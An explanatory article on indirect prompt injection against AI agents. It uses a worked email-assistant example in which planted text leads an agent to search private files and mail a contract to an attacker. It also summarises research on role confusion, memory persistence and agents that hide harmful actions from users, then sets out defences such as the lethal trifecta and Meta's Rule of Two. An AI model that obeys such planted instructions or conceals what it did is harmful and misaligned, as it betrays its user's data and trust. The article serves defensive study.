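# How instructions hidden in content can turn an AI agent's tools into an attack

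## How can text that an agent merely reads lead it to act?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, read what they return, and decide what to do next. A tool is any function the surrounding software lets the model use, such as sending an email, querying a database, fetching a web page or writing a file. People give agents access to their mail, documents and accounts so that the agents can do chores there. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits that access by planting instructions in something the agent will later read, such as an email or a web page. The agent acts on those instructions with permissions its user gave it for other purposes, so the attacker doesn't need to log in or communicate with the agent directly.

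Unlike ordinary email software, an agent will sometimes send out files because a message it reads contains a request for them. This happens because of how the agent's loop feeds text to the model.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, turns that text into actions. A program around the model combines the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a finished answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

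Take an email assistant with three tools: read inbox, search files and send mail. Its user asks it to deal with a supplier's question that came in this morning. In ordinary use the run goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the developer's rules, a description of the three tools and the user's request.
2. The model requests the read-inbox tool. The program runs it and appends the morning's messages to the prompt.
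3. The supplier wants to know which delivery date the contract gives, so the model requests a file search. The program appends the contract.
4. The model requests the send-mail tool, supplying the supplier's address and a short reply. The program sends the email.
5. The model writes a line to the user confirming that the supplier has an answer, and the loop ends.

At step 3, the assistant searched the user's files because of words in somebody else's email. The user never mentioned a contract. The assistant was doing its job, since an assistant whose actions never depended on what it had just read would be close to useless.

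At step 4, the program receives a well-formed request with a recipient and a body, but no record of which sentence in the prompt led to it.

Text that an agent reads also stays in its later prompts. In Codex, each new prompt contains the previous one unchanged, so a message the agent read at its second step is still in the prompt at its twentieth, unless the software has replaced a very long conversation with a shorter version.

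### One stream for instructions and data

At each step, the model reads text called its context window. This holds the developer's rules, the user's request and all the tool results in one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software splits text. According to Bolin, Codex labels each item in the opening prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should have. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. OpenAI trains its models to follow a similar ranking, in which tool results come last.

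So a model has some grounds for treating a command in an email differently from a command by its user. But it has learned this ranking from examples, and no mechanism in the software enforces it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and a careless site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, and it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in the CV asking for approval.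 The model may follow that line instead of assessing it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer and writer Willison (2025) also argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Their behavior varies between runs, and training can make them more resistant. Unlike an SQL command that reaches an unprotected database, which simply runs, a planted instruction makes an unwanted action more likely but does not guarantee it.

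### The same assistant with one hostile email

Suppose an attacker wrote one of this morning's messages. The user makes the same request as before, and the read-inbox tool returns the attacker's message along with the supplier's. The attacker's message contains an instruction disguised as part of the assistant's work. If the model follows it, the model next requests a file search for a document the user never asked about, and the program appends the document. The model then requests the send-mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient, and the program sends the email. The assistant may also answer the supplier, so the user sees only the expected confirmation.

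The attack used all three permissions, and the assistant was entitled to every one of them. Two safeguards were missing or failed. The model did not keep material to read apart from instructions to follow, and no check stood between its request and the outgoing mail. (Private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward, all in one agent, make up what Willison calls the lethal trifecta.)

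In security research, a threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker can put text in something the agent will read, but does not control the user, the developer's rules, the model or the tools. The attacker has no stolen password and no malicious program on the user's computer, and sees nothing of the session unless the agent sends something out.

An attacker who can only supply text for an agent to read is in a weak position by the usual standards of computer crime, but that position is very easy to reach. Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in their inbox. Untrusted content must therefore mean anything in the context window that someone other than the user or developer *could* have written, whether or not anyone has abused it. To estimate the damage, David C proposes assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the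 tools. For an email assistant, that means searching the user's files at will and sending mail in the user's name. This is an upper limit, because the attacker still has to get the model to comply, perhaps with a single message and no chance to see what went wrong.

### What indirect prompt injection is not

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks an application by trying to override the developer's instructions, for example to make a customer-service bot reveal its hidden rules. This usually harms the developer. In indirect prompt injection, the victim is the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

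Jailbreaking is an attempt to get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, gives a recipe for napalm as an example. In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", Willison (2024) objected to using one term for the other, and Willison's later essay gives a practical reason for keeping them separate. Developers who think the two are the same tend to conclude that prompt injection embarrasses the model's maker but isn't their problem. Usage still hasn't settled, and the security company Pillar Security points out that two standard catalogues of AI attacks, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

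The distinction matters because the defences differ. A model could refuse every dangerous question and still email someone a contract when it shouldn't, since assistants routinely send contracts. The act is objectionable only because the wrong person wanted it done.

### Where the idea came from

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that a language model's attacker would be the person prompting it. Microsoft had just connected Bing Chat to live web search, and OpenAI was adding plugins to ChatGPT, so models were starting to read text that neither their makers nor their users had chosen. Greshake and colleagues argued that for such a model, processing untrusted retrieved text is like running arbitrary code, because the text can determine which functions the application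 calls next.

They tested this on their own chat application, built on OpenAI models including GPT-4. The application could search, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts in an address book and store notes in a memory. They also tested the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and Bing Chat. For Bing Chat, they used web pages stored on their own computer so that the public wouldn't come across the planted text.

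The threats they foresaw cover most of what computer criminals already do:

- *Information gathering*: stealing personal data, credentials or chat sessions.
- *Fraud*: using a trusted assistant to pass on phishing links.
- *Intrusion*: gaining lasting or remote control of the model.
- *Malware*: spreading harmful links, or the injection itself.
- *Manipulated content*: false summaries, hidden sources or undisclosed advertising.
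- *Availability*: slowing the service down or making it useless.

In one demonstration, the mock email client received a poisoned message, read the address book and forwarded the message to the contacts in it, whose own assistants might then read it. In another, the injected instructions caused the agent to save them to its memory. After the researchers reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation. It then read the saved note and came under the attacker's influence again.

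Bing Chat also followed prompts on a web page that its filter would have blocked if the user had typed them. The attacker did not have to spell out the steps. In a test where Bing Chat was meant to get the user's real name, Greshake and colleagues gave it little more than that goal, and it came up with its own friendly questions. An injected prompt can therefore work with less detail than code, since a conventional program does not fill in parts its author left out. It is also less reliable, because a model may ignore an instruction, while a processor executes every valid one.

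These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. Every tool in the home-made application returned prepared content, and the paper contains no success rates. The attack on Copilot became much weaker once the researchers embedded the planted text in a larger program. However, they reported that the prompts were rather simple to write and that many worked on the first attempt.

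### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

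Nobody had broken in, and the permission check worked as designed. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Willison has applied the term "confused deputy" to language models with tools, and most of the concept fits. The email assistant has the user's authority over files and mail, which the attacker lacks. The send-mail tool checks whether the assistant is allowed to send mail. It is, so the email the attacker wanted goes out under the user's name.

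Hardy's remedy for the compiler does not solve the problem for an AI agent. He proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it. But an email assistant that legitimately needs to search files and send mail must hold both permissions at once, and whatever the model has read still influences which one it uses. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage that confusion can do. An attacker's email can also give the assistant a different job, whereas Tymshare's customer only gave a file name to the compiler, which went on compiling.

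### How agents get their tools

The email assistant's developer could write all three tools, but developers and users increasingly plug in ready-made ones through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as those for one company's mail service. The agent's software gets a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model, which can then request any tool on it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol compare it to a USB-C port, a single socket that works with many devices. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard, and in July the maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

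Indirect prompt injection is older than the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP makes it easy to put together an agent whose combined permissions no one has thought about. Willison complains that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A user who connects a mail server and later a file server has built the email assistant, and neither server's developer reviewed the combination. The protocol's maintainers advise in its specification that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the NSA notes that the protocol cannot enforce such principles itself and that some products do not support recording these approvals. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox that limits file and network access, but Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to supply their own guardrails.

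## What has to happen between the planted instruction and the harm?

Several steps have to succeed before the hostile email can make the user lose a contract. They happen in roughly the order below, and each can fail.

| Stage | In the email assistant | What defeats the attack here |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | The attacker's message arrives in the inbox. | A spam filter deletes it, or the inbox accepts only known senders. |
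| Retrieval | The read-inbox tool returns the message, and the program adds it to the context window. | The user asks about something else, or the agent finishes before it opens the message. |
| Adoption | The model treats a sentence in the message as something it should do. | The model treats the sentence as part of the message and carries on with the user's request. |
| Tool choice | The model requests a file search, then an email to the attacker with the contract in it. | The model picks the wrong file or garbles the address. |
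| Permission | The program accepts both requests. | A rule forbids mail to unknown addresses, or the user refuses the request. |
| Effect | The mail server delivers the contract. | A network block stops the message. |
| Notice | The user learns only that the supplier has an answer. | The assistant's reply mentions a second email, and the user asks about it. |

The user usually notices too late to save the contract, but can still limit the damage by warning colleagues and deleting the message before the agent reads it again.

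*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides such attacks differently, into seven steps that include persistence, remote control and spread to other systems. That scheme suits a long campaign better than the theft of a single contract. The paper also warns that attackers may skip steps, merge them or run several at once, which applies equally to the steps in the table.

### Getting in front of the model

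Once the message is in the inbox, the agent still has to read it. An assistant that reads all of this morning's messages will read the hostile one too. An assistant that searches a large archive is less likely to read it, since the search passes only the few closest matches to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 standard document collections and found that, under ordinary questions, the search never returned planted text that hadn't been tuned for retrieval.

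Many earlier tests had skipped the retrieval step. Some put the attack in the latest email and then had the user ask about that email. A high success rate in such a test shows how often the attack works once the agent has retrieved it, and the real rate may be much lower. But Chang and colleagues also showed that a capable attacker can get the attack retrieved, so a large archive is not reliable protection.

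### Why the model takes the text for an instruction

The software labels each part of the context window with its origin, and a model that relied on those labels would never obey instructions in a tool result. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models instead rely mostly on how the text sounds, so they give a sentence in a web page a user's authority if it reads like a user's request. They call this role confusion.

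To test the idea, the researchers had to measure whose text a model represents its input as being. They took passages of web text that contained no instructions and put each one under every label. Then they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's own effect on that activity.

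They then ran the probe on messages from 200 real conversations, using four models. Relabelling the users' messages as tool output had little effect, and the probe still gave a 76% to 88% probability that they came from the user.

How strongly a model registers a planted request as the user's helps predict whether the agent will carry it out. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted request the same and varied the text around it. They measured the model's internal activity before it began its response, and ranked the attempts by how strongly the request registered as the user's. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

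The account would also explain why some models score almost perfectly on fixed tests and then fail against people who keep rewording their attacks. A model can ignore a planted command because it recognises the text as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Only recognising the source would protect it against an attack with unfamiliar wording, and Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly rely on resemblance. Their evidence is good, but they probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and changing the text around a request might also affect compliance for reasons unrelated to roles.

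Role confusion doesn't cover every case, either. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the statement is true, the assistant should act on it. Nothing in the email imitates the user, and the model may know that a third party wrote it, but it has no way to check the approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of an information flow depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. An attacker can lie about any of these.

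One study tested models on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The two emails in a pair differed in one clause. One claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model should not have replied to either email. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that didn't.

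So the false claim made little difference. The larger failure was that the model often went beyond what its user had asked for. When the user asked for replies, it sent them more than 97% of the time, as it should. Two classifiers that Meta built to detect injections were about as good as chance at telling the versions apart, because neither version contained the stock phrases of an attack.

Identifying who wrote a sentence and deciding whether to believe it are separate problems, so a model that always got the first right would still have to solve the second.

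### Two ways to hijack a tool call

Once the model has adopted the attacker's goal, it has to turn that goal into tool calls. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence based on what caused each call, distinguishes two kinds of attack. A control-flow attack needs a tool that the user's task did not. A data-flow attack uses only tools the task already needed but changes their inputs, such as the recipient or the content.

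Suppose the user asks the email assistant only to summarise the inbox. That takes one tool, read inbox, so any attack that sends mail is a control-flow attack. The developer could stop it by withholding the send-mail tool during summaries. Now suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to the supplier. An attacker who changes the address the reply goes to, or the delivery date in it, has mounted a data-flow attack. The developer can't stop this attack by withholding tools, because the task needs all three.

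The same planted text can therefore produce either kind of attack, depending on what the user asked for. The theft of the contract falls between the two, because it needs no new tool but adds a search and an email that answering the supplier's question didn't require.

A data-flow attack may not need an instruction. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the user's plan exactly but use a value the attacker chose, such as the bank account number for a transfer. A forged invoice deceives human clerks in the same way.

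Data-flow attacks are harder to see because the agent's actions look normal. In the supplier example, the log shows the expected tools in the expected order, and a request to approve an email to the supplier wouldn't surprise the user. Only the address is wrong, and someone has to know the correct one to notice. The program can't simply reject every value from untrusted content, because the supplier's real address also came from an email.

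Sometimes the user has handed over the decision entirely. He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker adds an item, and the agent carries it out as the user asked. Their defence does not cover such cases, but it does cover partial delegation, such as an instruction to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately decide between Alice and Bob, but something has gone wrong if the email goes to Carol.

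### Whether the user notices

Most users see only the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that took this into account. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave no sign of it in its reply. The organisers chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent mail marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

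An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met the organisers' criteria. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about 53% of those, giving attackers an overall success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its reply met the criteria in 24% of those cases. The participants were trying to hide what they did and could see the conversation in advance, so agents may report ordinary attacks more often.

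In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last, so whether a hijack appears in the reply depends partly on when it happens. Users could read the log of tool calls instead, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check in practice.

### How far into the task the text appears

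An agent may finish its task before it reaches the planted text, or it may read the text and ignore it. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) tried to separate these outcomes by moving the text to different points in the task. ReAct agents, a common design, alternate between written reasoning and tool calls.

Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, four for each of five categories of attack: leaking calendar data, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. Each scenario had a normal sequence of three tools. At depth 1 the planted instruction came in the first tool's result, at depth 2 in the second's, and so on. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an address or a file path, appeared in a tool call that would act on it. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, and Anthropic's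 Claude Haiku 4.5.

These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, with a limit of five turns:

| Depth | Runs that reached the text | Runs that followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Depth protected the user only when the agent could finish the task without reading that far. Most of the drop in attack success from depth 1 to depth 2 happened because the agent stopped early. When asked what meetings the user had that week, it answered from the calendar and never called the contact lookup that would have returned the planted text. Attack success didn't drop in tasks with files, because the agent has to find a file before it can open it. In those tasks, the attack succeeded in two of four scenarios at depth 1 and three of four at depth 2.

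We can learn little from the zeros at depths 4 and 5, because no scenario needed a fourth tool. They don't show that an agent making hundreds of tool calls is safe from text it reads late in the run.

Changing the turn limit from five to three or seven had almost no effect. An agent that finishes in two steps doesn't use the extra turns. Success at depth 1 was 60% with limits of three and five and 65% with seven, a difference of one run. At depths 2 and 3, it didn't change.

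Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attack at any depth. But in nine of its 20 runs at depth 1, it called no tools, so it never saw the planted text. In the other 11, it used tools and resisted the attack. Rashidi rightly warns that an agent that avoids its tools is less useful as well as safer. Rashidi also predicts that the attack's success rate against Haiku would climb towards 60% if Haiku had to use tools in every scenario, but the 11 runs in which it used them don't support this.

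### Multiplying the stages

Rashidi writes the success rate as a product: the chance that the agent reaches the text, times the chance that it follows the text once there. For the three depths within the normal sequence, this gives:

- Depth 1: 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60
- Depth 2: 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20
- Depth 3: 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

The products match the measured rates because they have to. The second factor counts only runs that had already reached the text.

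That factor also falls with depth, and Rashidi suggests that harmless results from earlier tools make a stray command easier to dismiss. Alternatively, tasks long enough to reach depth 3 may differ from the rest. The drop from 57% to 29% may also be chance, since there were only seven runs at each of the two deeper positions and the difference is two runs.

The same arithmetic applies to the email assistant. In an invented example, the hostile message gets past the spam filter 80% of the time, and the assistant reads it in 90% of those cases. The model adopts the instruction in 20% of the cases where it reads the message, and gets both the file and the address right in half of those. If nothing blocks the call or the delivery, the chance of a theft is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 7.2%. If half of those thefts go unnoticed, the chance of a silent theft is 3.6%.

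Halving any factor halves the result, and a rule that always blocks mail to unknown addresses reduces it to zero, however persuasive the message is. But an attacker who sends the message to 1,000 such users can expect about 72 thefts.

This works only if each figure is conditional on everything before it. It's tempting to measure the stages separately and multiply the results, which assumes that they are independent. A contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran on a simulated email assistant shows how far off that can be. Participants wrote emails that had to reach the assistant, escape its defences and make it send a specified message to a specified address. In the main phase:

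- Participants made about 371,000 submissions.
- The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them. (In half the levels, retrieval was automatic.)
- 180,000 of those escaped detection.
- 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the send-mail tool.
- 6,100 of those had the right recipient, and 3,000 also had the right content.

That is a success rate of 0.8%. The organisers also recorded what the detected emails would have done. Of those 183,000 emails, 34,000 (19%) triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones, so emails that triggered the tool were more likely to be detected.

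About 49% of submissions reached the assistant undetected, and 6.6% produced a fully correct tool call, whether or not they were detected. An analyst who measured these stages separately and multiplied the rates would predict a success rate of 3.2%, four times the actual one. Some of that gap may exist because the contest results combined two models and several defences of different strengths.

Dependence can also hurt the defender. The contest's organisers tested two versions of one detector, TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads an email. On attacks that had triggered the tool, one version missed 24% and the other 12%. About 7% got past both, compared with the 3% expected if their misses were independent, because the two versions tended to miss the same emails.

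Repeated attempts aren't independent. In their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants which objectives each submission had met and didn't penalise failures, so participants could learn from each try. Teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed 89 tries on average, and those that beat a language model acting as judge needed 506. An attacker outside a contest rarely gets such feedback.

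## Which combinations of permissions widen the damage, and how common are they?

An attacker could steal a contract through the email assistant because it read strangers' mail, searched private files and sent messages. Removing any one of those permissions would prevent the theft, even if the attacker's text took complete control of the model. Any developer can leave out a tool, but nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions.

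### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison named the combination of untrusted content, private data and outward communication the "lethal trifecta". He advises people who assemble their own agents never to combine all three.

The ability to send data out is the easiest permission to overlook. A tool that fetches web pages can leak data, because the agent chooses the address and can put stolen text in it. So can a chat window that loads images from any website, or a link that the user clicks. Removing the send-mail tool may therefore leave other routes open. When researchers reported data thefts from commercial assistants, the vendors usually closed the route the attack had used. That protects the data even if the model is still as easy to fool. But people who connect tools from several suppliers have no vendor to do this for them.

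A single tool can also supply more than one part of the trifecta. A tool that reads email supplies two, because an inbox contains private data and anyone who knows the address can send messages to it. GitHub's official MCP server supplies all three, because it can read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that outsiders can see.

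Some agents have the trifecta by default. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, uses the example of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on its user's own device. OpenClaw can read the user's files, take in web pages and emails, and act on outside services. Its model, which reads untrusted text, runs in the same security domain as the software that executes its tool calls, and that software has full privileges on the machine.

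Willison (2025) concedes in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. Google's guidance on agent security, which Willison summarised in June, lists "rogue actions" as a risk alongside the disclosure of sensitive data. An agent that deletes a folder because of instructions in a web page discloses nothing, but the user still loses the folder.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover such actions. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in any one session:

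- **[A]** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a setting. A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must provide another reliable way to validate them.

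Meta illustrates the three permitted pairs with an imaginary email agent and three other imaginary products:

| Pair | How the email agent gives up the third property | Meta's other example |
|---|---|---|
| [AB] | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. | A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's details. It asks before it books or pays, and does not open web addresses it has constructed itself. |
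| [AC] | It has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. | A research assistant browses freely, in an isolated browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. |
| [BC] | It reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. | A coding agent changes a company's live systems, but reads only material whose authorship the software has checked. |

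These limits work whatever the model does, but each pair still has gaps. An [AB] agent that writes only to trusted recipients can't mail a contract to a stranger, but an attacker could still change the delivery date in its reply to the real supplier. A [BC] agent that reads only friends' mail will read a hostile message that a friend forwards. An [AC] agent may receive private information in the user's request itself, so Meta suggests warning users how the agent might share their data.

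Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web with no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical study of agent defences, considers an agent that reads an attacker's email, then a secret, and only then locks its communications. An instruction planted in the email can make the agent send the secret before the lock closes. Locking communications after the email but before the secret protects the secret, but before the lock, the instruction can still make the agent send whatever it had in memory at the start. Changing pairs therefore prevents theft only if communication stops before the private data arrives and the session began with nothing worth stealing.

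### Harm without private data

Willison liked the Rule of Two "a lot", but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every permitted pair "safe", including untrusted input combined with the ability to change state. That pair can do harm even if the agent never sees anything private. For example, an agent might read suggestions from the public and update a shop's online prices. A planted instruction could make it cut every price to a penny.

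Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, such as an isolated sandbox. Under this definition, the price-list agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Meta also changed the label on the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

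Ayzenberg's clarification answers the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than it first looks. A tool that can change something important gives an agent both [B] and [C]. Those are the two properties the rule allows, so the agent must either avoid untrusted input or work under supervision. Developers also have to decide for themselves which systems matter. A developer who takes [B] to mean only "private data" will wrongly conclude that the price-list agent complies.

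In its post, Meta presents the rule as a minimum that supplements ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Meta also warns that designs following the rule can fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule does not cover milder results of prompt injection, such as false statements in an agent's answer.

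### What one session leaves for the next

Meta counts properties per session, so an attack can be spread over two sessions. Suppose an agent browses the web and saves notes on Monday, with no access to private data. On Tuesday it reads those notes and the user's files and sends email, but takes in no new content from outside. Each session appears to have only two properties. But if a web page planted an instruction in Monday's notes, Tuesday's session has private data, a way to send it out and an attacker's instruction.

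In a commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's own internal state. This matters because an attacker can exploit whatever an agent saves. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested this with 486 cases on an agent modelled on OpenClaw. In each case, the agent first received hostile content and could save something from it to its memory, its files or an application's data. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation and gave the agent an innocent request in a new session. On average across five models, the attacks succeeded in 42% of cases. Attacks meant to change the agent's actions, rather than its facts or preferences, succeeded in 36%.

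Deleting the original source doesn't necessarily help. In a *MemHarmBench* (2026) example, an imported note tells an agent to use a certain firm in future expense summaries. The agent stores this as a standing rule, which remains after someone removes the note. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that a model may refuse to carry out an instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model can find it.

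The Rule of Two can handle this if developers also treat anything an agent saves after reading untrusted content as untrusted, which security engineers call taint tracking. Tuesday's session would then have all three properties and would need supervision. This makes memory much less convenient, since an agent that reads the web every day will soon have few trusted notes.

### Permissions and the harms they allow

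Security specialists traditionally sort harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) gives examples of all three from prompt injections in commercial products. They appear in the table below as disclosure, alteration and disruption. A fourth column covers persistence, meaning that the attack outlasts the session. "Read" always means reading untrusted content.

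| Permissions | Disclosure | Alteration | Disruption | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read + search private data | None without a way out | False reports about the user's own files | Refusals, endless tasks | None |
| Read + send | The conversation so far | False messages in the user's name | Floods of mail | Planted text in other people's inboxes |
| Read + search private data + send | Private files | Convincing fraud based on private details | Floods of mail | Planted text in other people's inboxes |
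| Read + write files | Only if outsiders can read the files | Falsified records | Deleted or overwritten work | Instructions in files the agent will reread |
| Read + run code | Anything the code can reach, if it has a network connection | Any file or setting within reach | Stopped services, lost data | Programs that restart themselves |
| Read + remember | None at once | Slanted answers later | Refusals later | Instructions that return in later sessions |
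| Read + remember + send | Later conversations too | False messages later | Repeated floods of mail | Theft that continues until someone clears the memory |
| Read + spend | Order details, to a dishonest seller | Payments to the wrong party | An exhausted budget | Recurring charges |
| Read + delegate | Whatever the second agent can find and send | Whatever the second agent can change | Loops between agents | Instructions in the second agent's memory |

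These are the worst results that each set of permissions allows, and ordinary limits can reduce many of them. For instance, Rehberger tested whether a planted instruction could trap ChatGPT in an endless loop of tool calls and found that OpenAI had capped such loops at ten.

Permissions to run code and to delegate deserve particular suspicion, because they allow more than is obvious from a short list of tools. Code can fetch a page, read a file and send data out, so a single tool can supply the whole trifecta. An agent that can only read and delegate has, in effect, the permissions of any agent that will carry out its requests. Spending is also easy to overlook, because even an agent that never buys anything uses computing time that somebody pays for. Lecture slides from UT Austin list time and budget among the assets at risk, along with secrets and source code.

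### Counting the paths

The UT Austin slides reduce every attack to an untrusted source and a dangerous sink. A source is a tool through which untrusted content enters. A sink is a tool or channel through which data leaves or something changes. Theft usually needs a tool for finding private data in between. A developer can count the possible routes by multiplying:

theft paths = sources × private-data tools × sending tools

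Suppose an agent has two sources (an inbox and a web browser), three private-data tools (for files, a calendar and a customer database) and two sending tools (for email and chat). That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 three-step paths. In one, the agent reads a web page, searches the customer database and sends the result by chat.

If the user connects one more sending tool, the number of paths rises by six to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, because the new tool can be combined with each of the six existing pairs of source and private data. If the developer removes all the sending tools, the count falls to 2 × 3 × 0 = 0, but this is correct only if no hidden way to send data out remains, such as the images and links mentioned above.

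Paths that only alter things need no private data, so they have just two steps. If the same agent can also edit files, move appointments and delete messages, its two sources create 2 × 3 = 6 of these paths. They remain even after the developer removes every sending tool, which is Willison's objection to the original diagram. Only removing the sources would bring both counts to zero, but then the agent could read neither mail nor the web.

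A path may not be exploitable, because the model may ignore the instruction or a tool may refuse the call. The number of paths also doesn't measure severity, since one path to a company's payroll matters more than 18 paths to trivial information. The count is mainly useful for showing how quickly connecting another tool multiplies the combinations that need checking.

### How often the ingredients occur

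In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted tools that bring in outside text, read private data or send data over the network, the three parts of the trifecta. They collected 1,360 MCP servers, offering 12,230 tools, from three public listings. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and three reviewers checked its work, leaving 5,666 candidates. The researchers then ran the candidates in Cursor, a programming application with a built-in agent, and kept only those that did what their descriptions suggested.

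That left 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. A few could do more than one of these. About 27% of the servers had at least one such tool, but only two servers had all three capabilities.

The count of two is probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts on outside platforms that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated software or didn't run reliably. The researchers' test chains also include a Gmail server with one tool for reading mail and another for sending it. An inbox holds private data and accepts messages from strangers, so that server alone has the trifecta by Willison's definition.

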